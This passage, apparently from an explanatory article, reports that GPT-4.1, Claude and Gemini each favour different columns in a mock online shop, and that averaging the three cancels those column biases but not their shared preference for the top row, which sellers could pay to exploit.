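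A customer could instead consult several companies' agents, but this would cancel out only the biases that the agents don't share, as with the drug companies' models in Collina and colleagues' example. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the right-hand side. With GPT-4.1 alone, a product's odds of selection are about 3.1 times as high in the best column as in the worst. Averaging the three models' estimated preferences reduces this to 1.3 times. But all three models favoured the top row, and under the same average a product's odds are still 2.4 times as high there as in the bottom row. Sellers would still have good reason to pay the shop for a place in the top row.
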